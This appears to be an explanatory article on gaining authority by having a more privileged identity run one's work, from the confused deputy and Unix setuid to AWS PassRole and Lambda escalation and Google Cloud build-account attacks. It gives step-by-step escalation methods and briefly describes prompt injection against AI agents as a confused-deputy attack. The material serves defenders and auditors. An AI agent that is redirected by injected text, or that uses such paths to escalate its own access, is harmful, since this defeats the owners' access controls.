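# Gaining authority by having a more privileged identity run your work

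## How work can run with more authority than its author has

Multi-user computer systems attach permissions to accounts. Every running program runs under an account, and the system checks that account's permissions whenever the program tries to open a file, query a database or call another service. The program's author may have a different account with far fewer permissions. The author can then do things the system would not let them do directly, by writing a program that does them and getting it to run under the stronger account. Unix has had a general mechanism for this since the early 1970s, and databases, cloud platforms, build systems and AI agents have their own versions.

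A *principal* is any person, program or agent to which a system grants permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also calls it the unit of accountability. *Work* is whatever a principal supplies for something else to carry out, such as code, a configuration file, a query, a container specification (a description of a packaged program to start) or a prompt. The *executor* is the service or process that runs the work, such as a database engine or a CI pipeline (automated jobs that build and test software when its code changes). The *execution identity* is the account or role whose permissions apply while the work runs.

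The most ordinary example is a program that one person writes and another runs. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the common desktop systems of the early 2000s, it ran with all the authority of the user who started it, so it could have searched that user's email and sold what it found without breaking any rule of the operating system.

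### Permission and authority

Access-control theory distinguishes a program's *permission* from its *authority*. Permission covers the actions the program may perform directly on the objects it has access to. Authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, illustrates the difference with /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix lists its accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text he asks for into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, and neither of them has broken a rule.

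Bob's authority comes from three facts. Two of them, that Bob may talk to Alice and that Alice may write the file, appear in the system's permission tables. The third is how Alice behaves or, if Alice is a program, what its code does. An auditor who reads only the tables will correctly conclude that Bob lacks permission to write the file, but may wrongly conclude that the file is safe from him. Miller says checking current permissions is trivial but unsafe to rely on.

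Nobody can in general calculate authority exactly, because it depends on what programs will do, but an analyst can calculate upper bounds. For a crude bound, the analyst needs only a map of the permissions and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. This method catches every danger but also flags many harmless arrangements. A tighter bound also accounts for how some trusted programs behave. Miller's definitions were informal. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language.

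The distinction also makes the principle of least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to give each program only the privileges it needs, ambiguous. Miller points out that it could mean least permission or least authority, and that a system can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the best-known account of authority being misused. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

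Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it on their own programs and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary users had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own home directory.

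The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

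A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that is led into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name first doesn't solve the problem. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some users may have legitimate access to that directory. A rule against BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed and would need an update whenever the staff added a new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice that it had become wrong, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

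Hardy blames the accident on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and its license. It needed the license to write the statistics and should have used the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied when it asked to open a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities. This would have prevented the accident, but some applications soon needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority other than access to files.

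Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two Unix commands for copying a file. *cp* receives two file names, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might name. When the user redirects its input and output, *cat* receives two files that are already open and needs no other access to make the copy.

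### Setuid: running a program as its owner

Tymshare's license was a special arrangement for one system, but Unix has a general mechanism. In Unix's basic scheme, each file has an owner, and a few bits record whether the owner and other users may read, write or execute it. Dennis Ritchie's patent on the general mechanism, *Protection of Data File Contents* (1979), gives an example of a rule that those bits cannot express. An accounting file records how much computer time each user has consumed. Each user should be able to see only their own record, but permission to read the file would reveal all of them.

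Ritchie's solution was to add one more bit, the set-user-ID or *setuid* bit. When someone runs a program file with this bit on, the system changes the program's effective user ID, which determines file access, to the file owner's ID. In the patent's example, user 18 starts a program that belongs to user 33. The program can open user 33's private files while it runs, and the effective ID returns to 18 when it ends. The actual ID of the person who started the program remains available throughout. The owner of the accounting file can therefore publish a setuid program that checks who is running it and prints the requested record only if it belongs to that person.

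A person who starts a setuid program runs it with the owner's identity, but the owner has written the code and decided in advance what that person can do with it. Ritchie and Thompson note in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* that anyone may set the setuid bit on their own files without asking an administrator. Unix also used the mechanism for its own commands. Only the *super-user*, the account exempt from the usual restrictions on files, could make the system call that created an empty directory, so the ordinary command for creating one was a setuid program owned by the super-user. The command first checked whether the user running it had the right to create that directory.

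### Misled programs and programs that run anything

Setuid can fail in two different ways, and Ritchie (1977) warned about both in *On the Security of UNIX*. An early version of the *mail* command was a setuid program owned by the super-user, so that it could deliver messages into directories that their owners had closed to other people. Because it didn't check its input carefully, anyone could use it to mail themselves another user's private file. Worse, a user could get it to write a "message" into the password file, and so create a login with super-user powers. The program was a confused deputy, meaning that it had a fixed purpose but its input could make it misuse its authority.

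Ritchie also warned about setuid files that users other than the owner can write to. Any such user can replace the file's contents with their own program, which the system will then run under the owner's identity. This requires no crafted input or bug in the code, because the executor runs whatever the file holds. Anyone who can supply work to such an executor effectively has the permissions of its execution identity.

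A programmer can repair *mail* by adding checks, and even before the repair an attacker can cause only the effects that *mail*'s code can produce. An executor that runs anything has no faulty code to repair, but the defender can restrict who supplies the work or reduce the permissions of the identity it runs under.

An AI agent may have a narrow assigned task, but text in its input can redirect it, an attack known as *prompt injection*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. It advises designers to judge the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Following that advice, a defender should treat an agent that reads untrusted text much like an executor that runs anything.

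### Effective authority

For executors that run whatever they receive, a short definition captures what a principal gains. Let A(x) be the set of things that x may do directly. Write x → y if x can have its own work run as y. The arrows chain: once x's work runs as y, it can do whatever y can do, and that may include supplying work to run as z. Let R(x) be the set containing x and every identity reachable from x along one or more arrows. The *effective authority* of x is then

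E(x) = the union of A(y) over all y in R(x).

Suppose x has 4 permissions, y has 10, and they have 3 in common. If x → y, then E(x) contains 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 permissions, 7 more than x has directly. If also y → z, where z has 5 permissions and 2 of them are already among those 11, then E(x) grows to 14, even though x cannot directly run anything as z. An administrator who looks up x's own permissions will find 4 in each case.

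E(x) leaves out confused deputies. Hardy's user could not run their own code under the compiler's license, so no arrow leads from the user to the compiler. The user gained only the ability to overwrite files in SYSX with debugging output. A cautious analyst can draw the arrow anyway, but E(x) is then an overestimate, like Miller's crude bound. Even where the arrow is correct, E(x) can be too high if the executor restricts the work further, for instance by blocking its network access.

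A launch adds no authority when x already has all of A(y) and all the authority of every identity reachable from y. If a system permitted only launches of this kind, nobody could gain authority by supplying work, but the system would be hard to use. A developer who should not read customer records may need to deploy an application that reads them. A build may need a credential for publishing releases that no individual programmer should hold. Shared services such as the accounting program exist to do things for users that users may not do themselves. Without launches that add authority, an organisation would have to give the stronger permissions to people directly, or have a few privileged staff run everything on request.

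Most systems therefore permit launches that add authority and try to control who can make them. When a principal asks to tie work to an execution identity, a *launch check* verifies that the principal may use that identity. For example, when a user assigns a role to a service on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, AWS checks that the user has permission to pass that role. Such a check need not compare A(y) with A(x). Whoever grants x permission to use y creates the arrow x → y, regardless of what y can do.

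Unix's rules on file ownership are an early precaution similar to the launch check. If users could write a program, turn on its setuid bit and then give the file to the super-user, their code would run with super-user powers. According to the Linux man-pages' *chown(2)*, only a privileged process may change a file's owner on Linux, and the system clears the setuid bit if an unprivileged user changes an executable file's owner or group. The Open Group's *pwrite, write*, part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, also allows a system to clear the bit when a program writes to the file. On a system that does so, new code written into a setuid file doesn't run with the owner's identity.

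### Four questions about any executor

To find out whether an arrangement gives someone extra authority, a defender can ask who writes the work, who chooses the identity it runs under, who starts it, and who receives the result. The Unix and Tymshare examples give these answers:

| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
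| Solitaire | The game's author | The user, by running it under their own account | The user | The user, and possibly the author |
| Setuid accounting program | The owner of the accounting file | The same owner, by setting the bit | Any user | That user, for their own record only |
| Hardy's compiler | Tymshare's staff | Tymshare's staff, who granted the license; the user's authority also applies | Any user | The user, in a file they name; statistics go to STAT |
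| Setuid file that others can write to, on a system that keeps the bit | Anyone who can write to it | The file's owner | Anyone who may execute it | Whoever starts it, or anyone the new code sends it to |

The accounting program and the writable setuid file use the same mechanism, and in both the same person chooses the identity. They differ in who writes the work, and that difference creates the danger. When one principal writes the work and a more privileged principal has supplied the identity it runs under, the writer gains authority.

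Who starts the work affects timing and reliability. An author who can also start it can use the stronger identity at will, while someone who writes a malicious card game has to wait for somebody to play it. The wait may be short if a schedule or an automatic trigger starts the work without anyone looking at it first. Who receives the result matters most when the work reads secrets. Reading a password helps the author only if the password gets back to them, through a log, a file they can read or a network connection, whereas deleting a file does damage even if the author never sees any output.

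## AWS: passing a role to a new cloud function

AWS Lambda runs small programs, called functions, without the developer having to manage a server. The developer uploads the code, and Lambda runs it whenever someone calls the function or an event triggers it. Most functions need other AWS services, for instance to read a file from S3, the AWS storage service. A function accesses these services with the permissions of its execution role, an identity the developer chooses when creating the function. The iam:PassRole permission determines which roles a developer may choose.

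### Roles and their two policies

AWS manages identities through IAM (Identity and Access Management). An IAM user normally represents one person or program and can have long-lived credentials. A *role* has no long-lived credentials, so a principal *assumes* the role and receives temporary ones. Until those credentials expire, the principal can make requests with the role's permissions.

Each role has a *permissions policy*, which lists the actions it may perform and the resources it may perform them on, and a *trust policy*, which lists the principals that may assume it. For a role that functions will use, an administrator lists the Lambda service in the trust policy. AWS engineers say that such a role trusts Lambda.

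A trust policy of this kind keeps people from assuming the role, but it doesn't control whose code runs under it. Suppose a payroll role trusts only Lambda. No developer can assume it directly, but Lambda will assume it for any function in the account configured to use it, whoever wrote the code. AWS therefore needs a separate rule about who may assign the role to a function.

### What iam:PassRole permits

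That rule is the launch check. An administrator adds a statement to the developer's policy. The statement allows iam:PassRole and lists the roles the developer may pass. It identifies each role by its ARN (Amazon Resource Name, the unique identifier of an AWS object), and an asterisk can stand for all or part of the ARN. Google Cloud has an equivalent permission.

PassRole is a permission, not an operation that anyone can call. According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, the developer sends an ordinary CreateFunction request with the role's ARN as a parameter. Lambda then checks that the developer may create functions and may pass that particular role, and it rejects the request if either permission is missing. Lambda repeats the check if someone later gives the function a different role, but not each time the function runs.

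For Lambda to use the role, the developer's policy must allow PassRole on it and no other applicable policy may deny the request. The role must also trust Lambda and be in the same AWS account as the developer. In some cases a service will create the resource even if the role doesn't trust it, but the service can't then act under the role. For work that crosses accounts, AWS describes how to create a local role that can assume a role in the other account, and then pass the local one.

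Services also have their own roles, which AWS calls service-linked roles. When a service creates and uses one by default, the user hasn't passed a role, so PassRole doesn't apply. Auditors may have trouble finding out which calls do trigger the check. The security firm Security Risk Advisors (SRA) complains that AWS doesn't document them, but Sallai notes in *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM* that AWS's reference table marks CreateFunction as depending on PassRole.

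### Creating a function with an administrator role

In SRA's example, an attacker is working under Role A, which can create functions, invoke them and pass roles. Role B has administrator access, and its trust policy lets Lambda assume it.

1. The attacker writes code that does something Role A may not do. In a version from the security firm Rhino Security Labs, the code gives administrator permissions to the attacker's own user account.
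2. The attacker sends a CreateFunction request with this code and Role B's ARN. Lambda finds that Role A has both permissions and creates the function.
3. The attacker invokes the function.
4. Lambda assumes Role B and runs the code. IAM receives a valid request from an administrator and carries it out.

After the fourth step, the attacker's own account has administrator permissions, and deleting the function won't remove them. Every check up to that point returned the correct result. Lambda isn't a confused deputy here, because it is designed to run whatever code its users supply.

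An attacker who lacks permission to invoke functions may still be able to start the new function. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* describes connecting the function to a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, so that it runs whenever someone adds an item to the table. The attacker can add an item or wait for an application to do so.

An investigator has to reconstruct these steps from several log entries. CloudTrail, which records calls to AWS, has no entry for PassRole because PassRole isn't a call. The role's ARN appears in the CreateFunction entry, under the requester's identity. The function's later actions appear under a session of Role B. Elastic's *AWS IAM Sensitive Operations via Lambda Execution Role* advises investigators to match that session to a function, then trace how the function was deployed. The entry for the permissions change shows that Role B made it,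 but not who wrote the code.

### An account with twenty roles

An example account has 20 roles. Six of them trust Lambda, and one of those six has administrator permissions. A developer in the account can create and invoke functions but has few other permissions.

If the developer's policy allows PassRole on every role, the developer can have code run as any of the 6 roles that trust Lambda. One of these roles is an administrator, so the developer's effective authority covers the whole account. Lambda can't use the other 14 roles, but an administrator can rewrite their trust policies, so the developer can reach them with one more step. If the administrator role didn't trust Lambda, the developer would still gain the combined permissions of the other 5 roles, which might include access to a production database.

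Suppose the policy allows PassRole only on a role called invoice-reader, which trusts Lambda and can read one folder of invoices. The developer gains access to that folder and nothing else. If the company later creates another 30 roles, the developer can't pass any of them.

A policy that lets the developer pass only one role is only as safe as that role. If it is the administrator role, the developer again controls the whole account, but if it is one of the 14 roles that don't trust Lambda, the developer gains nothing through Lambda. If invoice-reader could change the code of other functions, the developer could use it to reach those functions' roles.

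Other people may also be able to reach the developer's permissions. SRA notes that any principal that can assume a role with PassRole effectively has PassRole too, and advises auditors to trace who can get into such roles as well as what the roles can pass. The security company Datadog built a practice environment with a similar chain, described in Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026). A user can assume one role, which can assume a second, which can assume a third. Only the third role has permission to open a particular storage bucket, but the user and the other two roles can reach its contents through the chain.

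### Why the check ignores what the role can do

Lambda checks only whether the developer may pass the role, not how powerful the role is. AWS leaves that to administrators and illustrates the danger with a user called Alice, who isn't allowed to use S3. If Alice can pass a service a role that has S3 access, the service can perform S3 actions for her. AWS tells administrators to make sure that users can't pass a role with more permissions than the administrator wants them to have. Under that advice, an administrator can still let a user pass a role with more permissions than the user already has.

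A stricter rule would also block launches that add authority on purpose, and AWS says applications typically run with different permissions from their developers'. AWS cannot determine whether the extra access is intended, because it has no way to establish what the function is for.

The comparison would also be hard to automate. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), an article about a tool for mapping AWS permissions, explains that whether AWS allows a request depends on its principal, action, resource and context. The rules are in several policies, often belonging to different teams. When a developer passes a role, the context of the function's future requests doesn't exist yet.

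Even a correct comparison could go out of date. An administrator may add permissions to a role months after a developer passed it to a function, and Lambda doesn't repeat the PassRole check when the function next runs. Every function that uses the role then gets the new permissions and so, in effect, does everyone who can change those functions' code.

### Functions that already have a role

Replacing an existing function's code requires the lambda:UpdateFunctionCode permission but not PassRole, because the function keeps its role. This is the cloud version of the setuid file that other users can write to.

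*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), an investigation by the security company Sysdig, reports that an attacker used this route on 28 November 2025. The victim had left credentials in publicly readable S3 buckets, and they belonged to a user who could read much of the account and change Lambda functions. The attacker first tried and failed to assume roles with names such as sysadmin and netadmin. The attacker then replaced the code of an existing function, which ran under an administrator role, three times.

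The first version of the code targeted a user called adminGH who, despite the name, wasn't an administrator. The last version created new access keys for an administrator. The attacker also raised the function's time limit from 3 seconds to 30 so that the code could finish. The function returned the new keys in its ordinary response, so the attacker didn't need a separate channel to get them out. The attacker went from stolen credentials to successful execution in eight minutes, and went on to use 19 different principals. Brucato and Clark suspect that the attacker wrote the code with a language model, because of its speed, comments and thorough error handling.

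Protecting a function's code alone isn't enough. The lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration permission covers settings such as memory and time limits, and many teams treat it as low-risk. It also lets someone change the function's role, but only if they have PassRole. In *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*, Grzelak (2026) tested what the permission allows without PassRole. Grzelak gave a privileged role to a function that only reported success, then tried to obtain the role's credentials from an account that could only change the configuration.

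The attempts relied on *layers*, packages of extra files that a function can load, including packages from someone else's AWS account. Grzelak first added a file that Python normally runs at startup, but this failed because Lambda makes the layer's files available to Python too late. Two other methods worked. One used Lambda's support for monitoring programs that run alongside a function, and the other used a setting that starts a chosen program before the function's own code. Both let the attacker's program obtain the role's credentials without changing the function's code. Grzelak concludes that permission to change a function's configuration should be treated as carefully as permission to replace its code.

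The four questions have different answers for new and existing functions:

| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New function | The person creating it | The same person, from the roles they may pass | That person, or an event they connect to it | Whoever invokes it, or anyone the code sends data to |
| Existing function with changed code or layers | Anyone who may change the code or configuration | Whoever gave the function its role earlier | Its usual callers and events, or the attacker if allowed to invoke it | Whoever invokes it, or anyone the new code sends data to |

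Other AWS services have existing resources that are open to the same kind of takeover. For example, the ssm:SendCommand permission lets its holder run commands on running virtual machines, each of which may have a role. IAMTrail's *AWSBackupOperatorAccess* describes a policy that AWS supplies for people who manage backups. The 29 November 2026 version of the policy allows ssm:SendCommand on any resource without conditions, and IAMTrail rates it a high risk. The rating is based only on that policy's text, so other policies in an account may still block the attack.

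### What a path needs in order to work

Security researchers call a permission, or a combination of permissions, that lets a principal gain further permissions a *privilege escalation path*. Finding the permissions in someone's policy doesn't prove that the path works. To gain authority through a new function, an attacker needs all of the following:

- permission to create functions and to pass a particular role, with no other policy that denies the request
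- a role in the same account that trusts Lambda
- something useful that the role can do and the attacker can't
- a way to start the function, or an event that will start it.

An attacker can use permission to change an existing function's code in place of the first item, but then depends on what is already in the account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) considers an attacker who can replace the code of every function. This attacker gains nothing if the account has no functions, or if the functions' roles have no permissions the attacker lacks. If no function has an administrator role, the attacker may gain other permissions but can't become an administrator directly. An attacker without permission to invoke the function has to rely on something else running it.

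To give a role to a virtual machine rented through AWS's EC2 service, the attacker also needs an *instance profile*, the container EC2 uses to attach a role to a machine. The attacker must then log in to the machine or give it a startup script.

### The catalogue of known paths

Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published a list of 21 escalation methods in 2018. Six pass a role to a new resource, such as a function or a virtual machine, and two take over an existing one. The other 13 change permissions, trust policies, group membership or login credentials without running any work. By 2021, a practice environment called IAM Vulnerable covered 31 paths. Datadog's public catalogue, Pathfinding.cloud, listed 65 when it opened in December 2025.

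The count was still 65 in January 2026, according to *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups* (Art and Maher, 2026). In June, *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) reported more than a dozen new paths. An AI system proposed them, and automated tests confirmed that they worked. If none of them was already in the catalogue, the total was close to 80 by mid-2026.

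Some of this growth comes from AWS adding services that can run code under a role. One entry involves Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. Some also comes from Datadog counting similar methods as separate paths when they need different permissions. For example, replacing a function's code and waiting for it to run is one path, and replacing the code and then invoking the function is another. The number measures how many combinations researchers have documented, and a given account may be open to none of them or to many.

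Scanning tools search an account's policies for these combinations, but they have not kept up. Datadog found that 27 of its 65 paths, or 42%, were not detected by any open-source tool it evaluated. In an earlier comparison, from 2021, four tools each found between 14 and 22 of the 31 paths then in IAM Vulnerable. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, from the same period, reports that no tool could find every known path without also raising false alarms.

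haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) reports a later test of five tools, which found between 7% and 93% of the paths. The author of the test also wrote the winning tool, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the 57 paths from its own catalogue. On the other 32, a tool called Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit found 28. The tool in last place, CloudFox, helps testers explore an account and isn't really a detector of escalation paths. A more telling result concerns PMapper, which maps how one principal can become another. It recognised the path through a new function but missed the replacement of an existing function's code. An administrator who relied on it could have removed every dangerous use of PassRole and still been open to the attack that Sysdig investigated.

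### Testing the defences

The most direct way to limit new functions is to name the roles each developer may pass. In the account with 20 roles, this reduced the developer's choice from 6 usable roles to 1. AWS advises against allowing PassRole on every role and recommends putting it in a separate policy statement. If a statement also covers other actions, those actions may need a broad list of resources, which would then apply to PassRole too.

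Administrators can also permit a group of roles by a shared prefix or path, so they don't have to update the policy for each new role. But if someone creates a powerful role under that prefix or path, every developer allowed to pass roles from there can pass it too.

The iam:PassedToService condition restricts which services may receive a role. Suppose that of the 14 roles that don't trust Lambda, 5 trust EC2, and that the developer may also start virtual machines. With PassRole on every role, the developer could use 11 roles. Allowing only Lambda reduces that to 6, but they still include the administrator role. The condition is most useful for roles that trust several services, though AWS prefers that each role trust only one.

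A *permissions boundary* is a policy that limits what a user's or role's other policies can grant but, as SpecterOps notes, grants nothing itself. An administrator can block PassRole by attaching a boundary to the developer, but that boundary can't restrict the function, which acts with the role's permissions. Attaching one to the role restricts every function that uses that role, including one whose code an attacker has replaced.

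AWS suggests letting developers create roles only if each has an approved permissions boundary and belongs to a particular path, and letting them pass only roles from that path. This works only if neither the developers nor the roles they pass can remove the boundary. cloud-audit's documentation lists several permissions that allow a principal to delete a boundary or replace it with a looser one.

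Service control policies apply across an organisation's accounts. AWS gives a sample policy that stops anyone from passing the security team's roles unless the caller has a tag marking them as a member of that team. A similar rule for the administrator role would leave the developer in the example with 5 usable roles, even if someone in the account had allowed PassRole on all 20. The rule wouldn't protect a function that already had the administrator role, because changing its code doesn't involve passing a role.

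AWS warns administrators not to limit PassRole to roles tagged as safe for developers, because the results aren't reliable. Administrators can use tags on the caller instead. A policy can insert the value of the caller's tag into the path of the roles that the caller may pass, and a caller without the tag can't pass any role. The administrator then has to control who can change callers' tags.

Existing functions need other protections. Brucato and Clark recommend letting people change the code of only specific functions, and keeping numbered versions of each function. If callers use an alias that points to a fixed version, an attacker has to change both the code and the alias before the new code takes effect. Grzelak recommends guarding against malicious layers by restricting which ones a developer may attach and requiring a signature from a trusted source. Grzelak thinks the signature requirement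 is probably the most valuable control, and also recommends alerts when layers change on functions with privileged roles.

Any of these controls can have gaps, so the role's own permissions determine how much damage is possible. The function in the Sysdig case could create keys for an administrator because it had an administrator role. If its role had only allowed it to read one storage bucket, the replacement code could have done little else.

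## Google Cloud: builds that start in the background under a stronger account

Google Cloud has a launch check much like PassRole in AWS, but between 2023 and 2026 researchers found several services in which the check didn't protect the account that ended up acting for the user. Often one managed service had started another in the background and attached an account automatically.

### Service accounts and the actAs permission

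A *service account* is an account for software rather than a person. Google Cloud customers keep their resources in *projects*, and administrators can create service accounts in a project and grant them roles. (A Google Cloud role is a bundle of permissions, unlike an AWS role, which is an identity.) Someone who creates a virtual machine or a function can attach a service account to it. Code running there can then get credentials for that account by querying the *metadata server* at a local address.

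To attach a service account to a resource at launch, a developer needs permission to create the resource and a permission called iam.serviceAccounts.actAs on the account. Administrators can grant actAs through the Service Account User role, either on one account or on every account in a project. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* distinguishes this role from Service Account Token Creator, which lets holders create credentials for the account directly. In practice the difference can be small, because a developer with actAs can attach the account to a machine and run code there that collects the account's credentials.

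Google Cloud automatically creates *default service accounts* in a project when the customer enables or uses certain services, such as Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines. The customer is responsible for managing these accounts. Depending on the organisation's settings, a default account may automatically receive the Editor role, which Google calls highly permissive. Google turned this automatic grant off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024.

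*Service agents* are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can work with a customer's resources. They aren't in the customer's project, and the console's list of who has access to the project omits them unless the user ticks a box.

### Services that skipped the check

Several services used to let users attach service accounts without the actAs permission. Google Cloud lists Cloud Composer, which schedules data-processing jobs, among them. Composer users could attach any service account in the project to an environment. Anyone who could deploy an application to App Engine, a hosting service, could run code as its default account, which automatically received the Editor role.

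Google now requires the check in these services, but it left the old behaviour in place for organisations where enforcement would have stopped users without actAs from deploying. These are also the organisations where the gap may give somebody extra authority. Their administrators can grant actAs to the people who need it and then turn on enforcement for each service.

Until 2024, Cloud Build, which builds and packages software, ran builds by default under an account that Google now calls the legacy Cloud Build service account. According to Google Cloud, a user with the Cloud Build Editor role can create and run a build trigger under this account without actAs, but needs actAs to use any other account. Administrators can't attach an access policy to the legacy account to list who may act as it. By default the account can read, change and delete files in the project's storage, upload packages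 and container images, and start more builds.

### ConfusedFunction

An attacker didn't need a Cloud Build role to reach this account. Tenable's *ConfusedFunction*, which the security company published in July 2024, shows that permission to create or update a function was enough. Cloud Functions is Google's counterpart to AWS Lambda. It takes the developer's source code and has Cloud Build turn it into a container image. The attack used that build:

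1. The attacker publishes a software package that contains an installation script.
2. The attacker deploys a function that lists the package as a dependency.
3. A service agent saves the function's source code in a storage bucket. Google starts a Cloud Build job in the project and attaches the default build account to it.
4. The job installs the dependencies and so runs the attacker's script. The script gets a token for the build account from the metadata server and sends it to the attacker.

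The attacker can then use the token to act as the build account. Tenable later found that the attack didn't need the external package, because Cloud Build also runs build scripts in the function's own source code.

A function therefore involves two accounts. The developer can choose the account that the finished function runs under, and needs actAs to attach it. The build runs earlier, under a different account that Google didn't require the developer to have permission to use. Tenable's term for Cloud Build, "confused deputy", fits Cloud Functions better, because Cloud Build is supposed to run whatever a build contains, while Cloud Functions started a build under a powerful account for a user who had no right to use it.

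Researchers at Ermetic, which Tenable later acquired, reported the problem on 13 July 2023. Google called it a "bypass of significant security controls" and paid a bounty, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability In Cloud Functions*. In 2024 Google let customers choose the account that builds a function. In May and June 2024 it also changed Cloud Build's default for new projects from the legacy account to the Compute Engine default account.

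Projects that had already run a build kept the legacy account as their default. Administrators can't remove it from such a project, but they can set an organisation policy that stops people from using it. Tenable advised customers to switch every function that still relied on the legacy account to a less privileged one.

The new default isn't necessarily weaker, because the Compute Engine default account may have the Editor role in an older organisation. Users who submit a build directly need actAs on that account. But for deploying source code to Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers and functions, Google Cloud lists the Service Account User role as a requirement only on the account that the finished service will use. Administrators should therefore limit what the build account can do and not rely on actAs to stop developers from using it.

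Even a service account created for builds needs some access. Google Cloud's *Custom Service Account for Cloud Build (1st gen)* recommends roles for writing logs, storing images and reading the function's source code from its bucket. An administrator can restrict the role for reading source code to buckets that hold function source code, but a malicious dependency might still read the code of other functions there. Tenable thinks Google's fix made the problem less severe but didn't eliminate it.

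### ConfusedComposer

Google's changes to Cloud Build left the same weakness in Composer. A Composer environment runs Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data jobs, and users can add Python packages to it. When someone added a package, Composer installed it through a Cloud Build job that ran in the customer's project under the project's default build account. Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) explains that pip, Python's package installer, ran the package's installation scripts during this job. An attacker could therefore use a package to take the build account's token, as in ConfusedFunction.

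The attacker needed only composer.environments.update, the permission to edit an environment. Tenable considered full ownership of the project "well within reach" from the build account. In older projects, the build account was usually the legacy account, but it could also be the Compute Engine default account. Changing Cloud Build's default account could therefore change which account the attacker reached, but it didn't prevent the escalation.

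Google fixed this case by making Composer install packages under the environment's own service account. It announced the change in the *Cloud Composer release notes* on 11 December 2024 and introduced it for new environments in Composer 2, the affected generation, on 10 January 2025. Upgrading an older environment to the fixed version didn't change the account it used for installations. Google began switching existing environments on 17 April 2025, five days before Tenable published its article.

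A Google spokesperson told SC Media that the company had "not seen any evidence of exploitation" (*Google fixes Cloud Composer privilege escalation vulnerability*). Exploitation might be hard to recognise, since anything an attacker did with a stolen token would appear in the logs as the build account's activity.

The fix applied to existing deployments, unlike the change to Cloud Build's default. But a user who can edit an environment can still run a package's installation script under the environment's account. Until spring 2025, users could create an environment without naming an account, and it would run under the Compute Engine default account. Google didn't replace that account in existing environments, so where the account has the Editor role, a user who can edit the environment can still gain broad access.

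### ImageRunner

Tenable's *ImageRunner* (2025) shows how an attacker could use a service agent's permissions without running any code as the agent. To deploy a new version of a Cloud Run service, a user gives the address of a container image, and a service agent fetches the image from the customer's registry. A user with run.services.update, plus actAs on the account the service ran under, could name any private image in the project, even without permission to read the registry.

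The user could also specify a command for the container to run at startup. Tenable deployed a private image with a command that opened a connection back to the researchers' machine, which let them look through the image's files. In a real attack, those files might include passwords or proprietary code.

The actAs check worked correctly here. The attacker was entitled to use the account that the container ran under, and the container received only that account's permissions. But Cloud Run was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the attacker gained the contents of private images because the service agent could read them.

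Google first responded, on 24 October 2024, that Cloud Run was working as intended. By 6 November it was preparing a fix, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Cloud Run* (2025). Cloud Run now checks that whoever creates or updates a service has permission to read its image. Google can make this check because fetching an image is one well-defined action, whereas an installation script might do anything its account allows.

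The new rule was in force everywhere by 28 January 2025. It also blocked legitimate deployments by people without read access, so Google had warned affected customers in November. The rule applied to an existing service only when someone next updated it.

### Why a review of the user's permissions misses the account

Suppose a developer can create functions and has actAs on only one service account, which can read a single folder of invoices. In AWS, a reviewer could find the equivalent role by reading the developer's PassRole statement.

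Before the 2024 changes to Google Cloud, the developer could read and delete files across the project and upload container images through the build account. A reviewer who applied the same method would have concluded that the developer could reach only the invoice folder, because the build account did not appear in the developer's permissions and the developer never named it. The developer and the build account were connected only by how Cloud Functions deployed code.

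To find such connections, a reviewer has to start with the services a user can operate, then work out which other services those start and under which accounts. Google provides a command that shows a project's default build account. Only some service agents record the original user in their log entries. *BSides Las Vegas 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a conference talk, describes the speaker's map of Google Cloud, which covered 153 services, 200 service agents and 133 dependencies between them.

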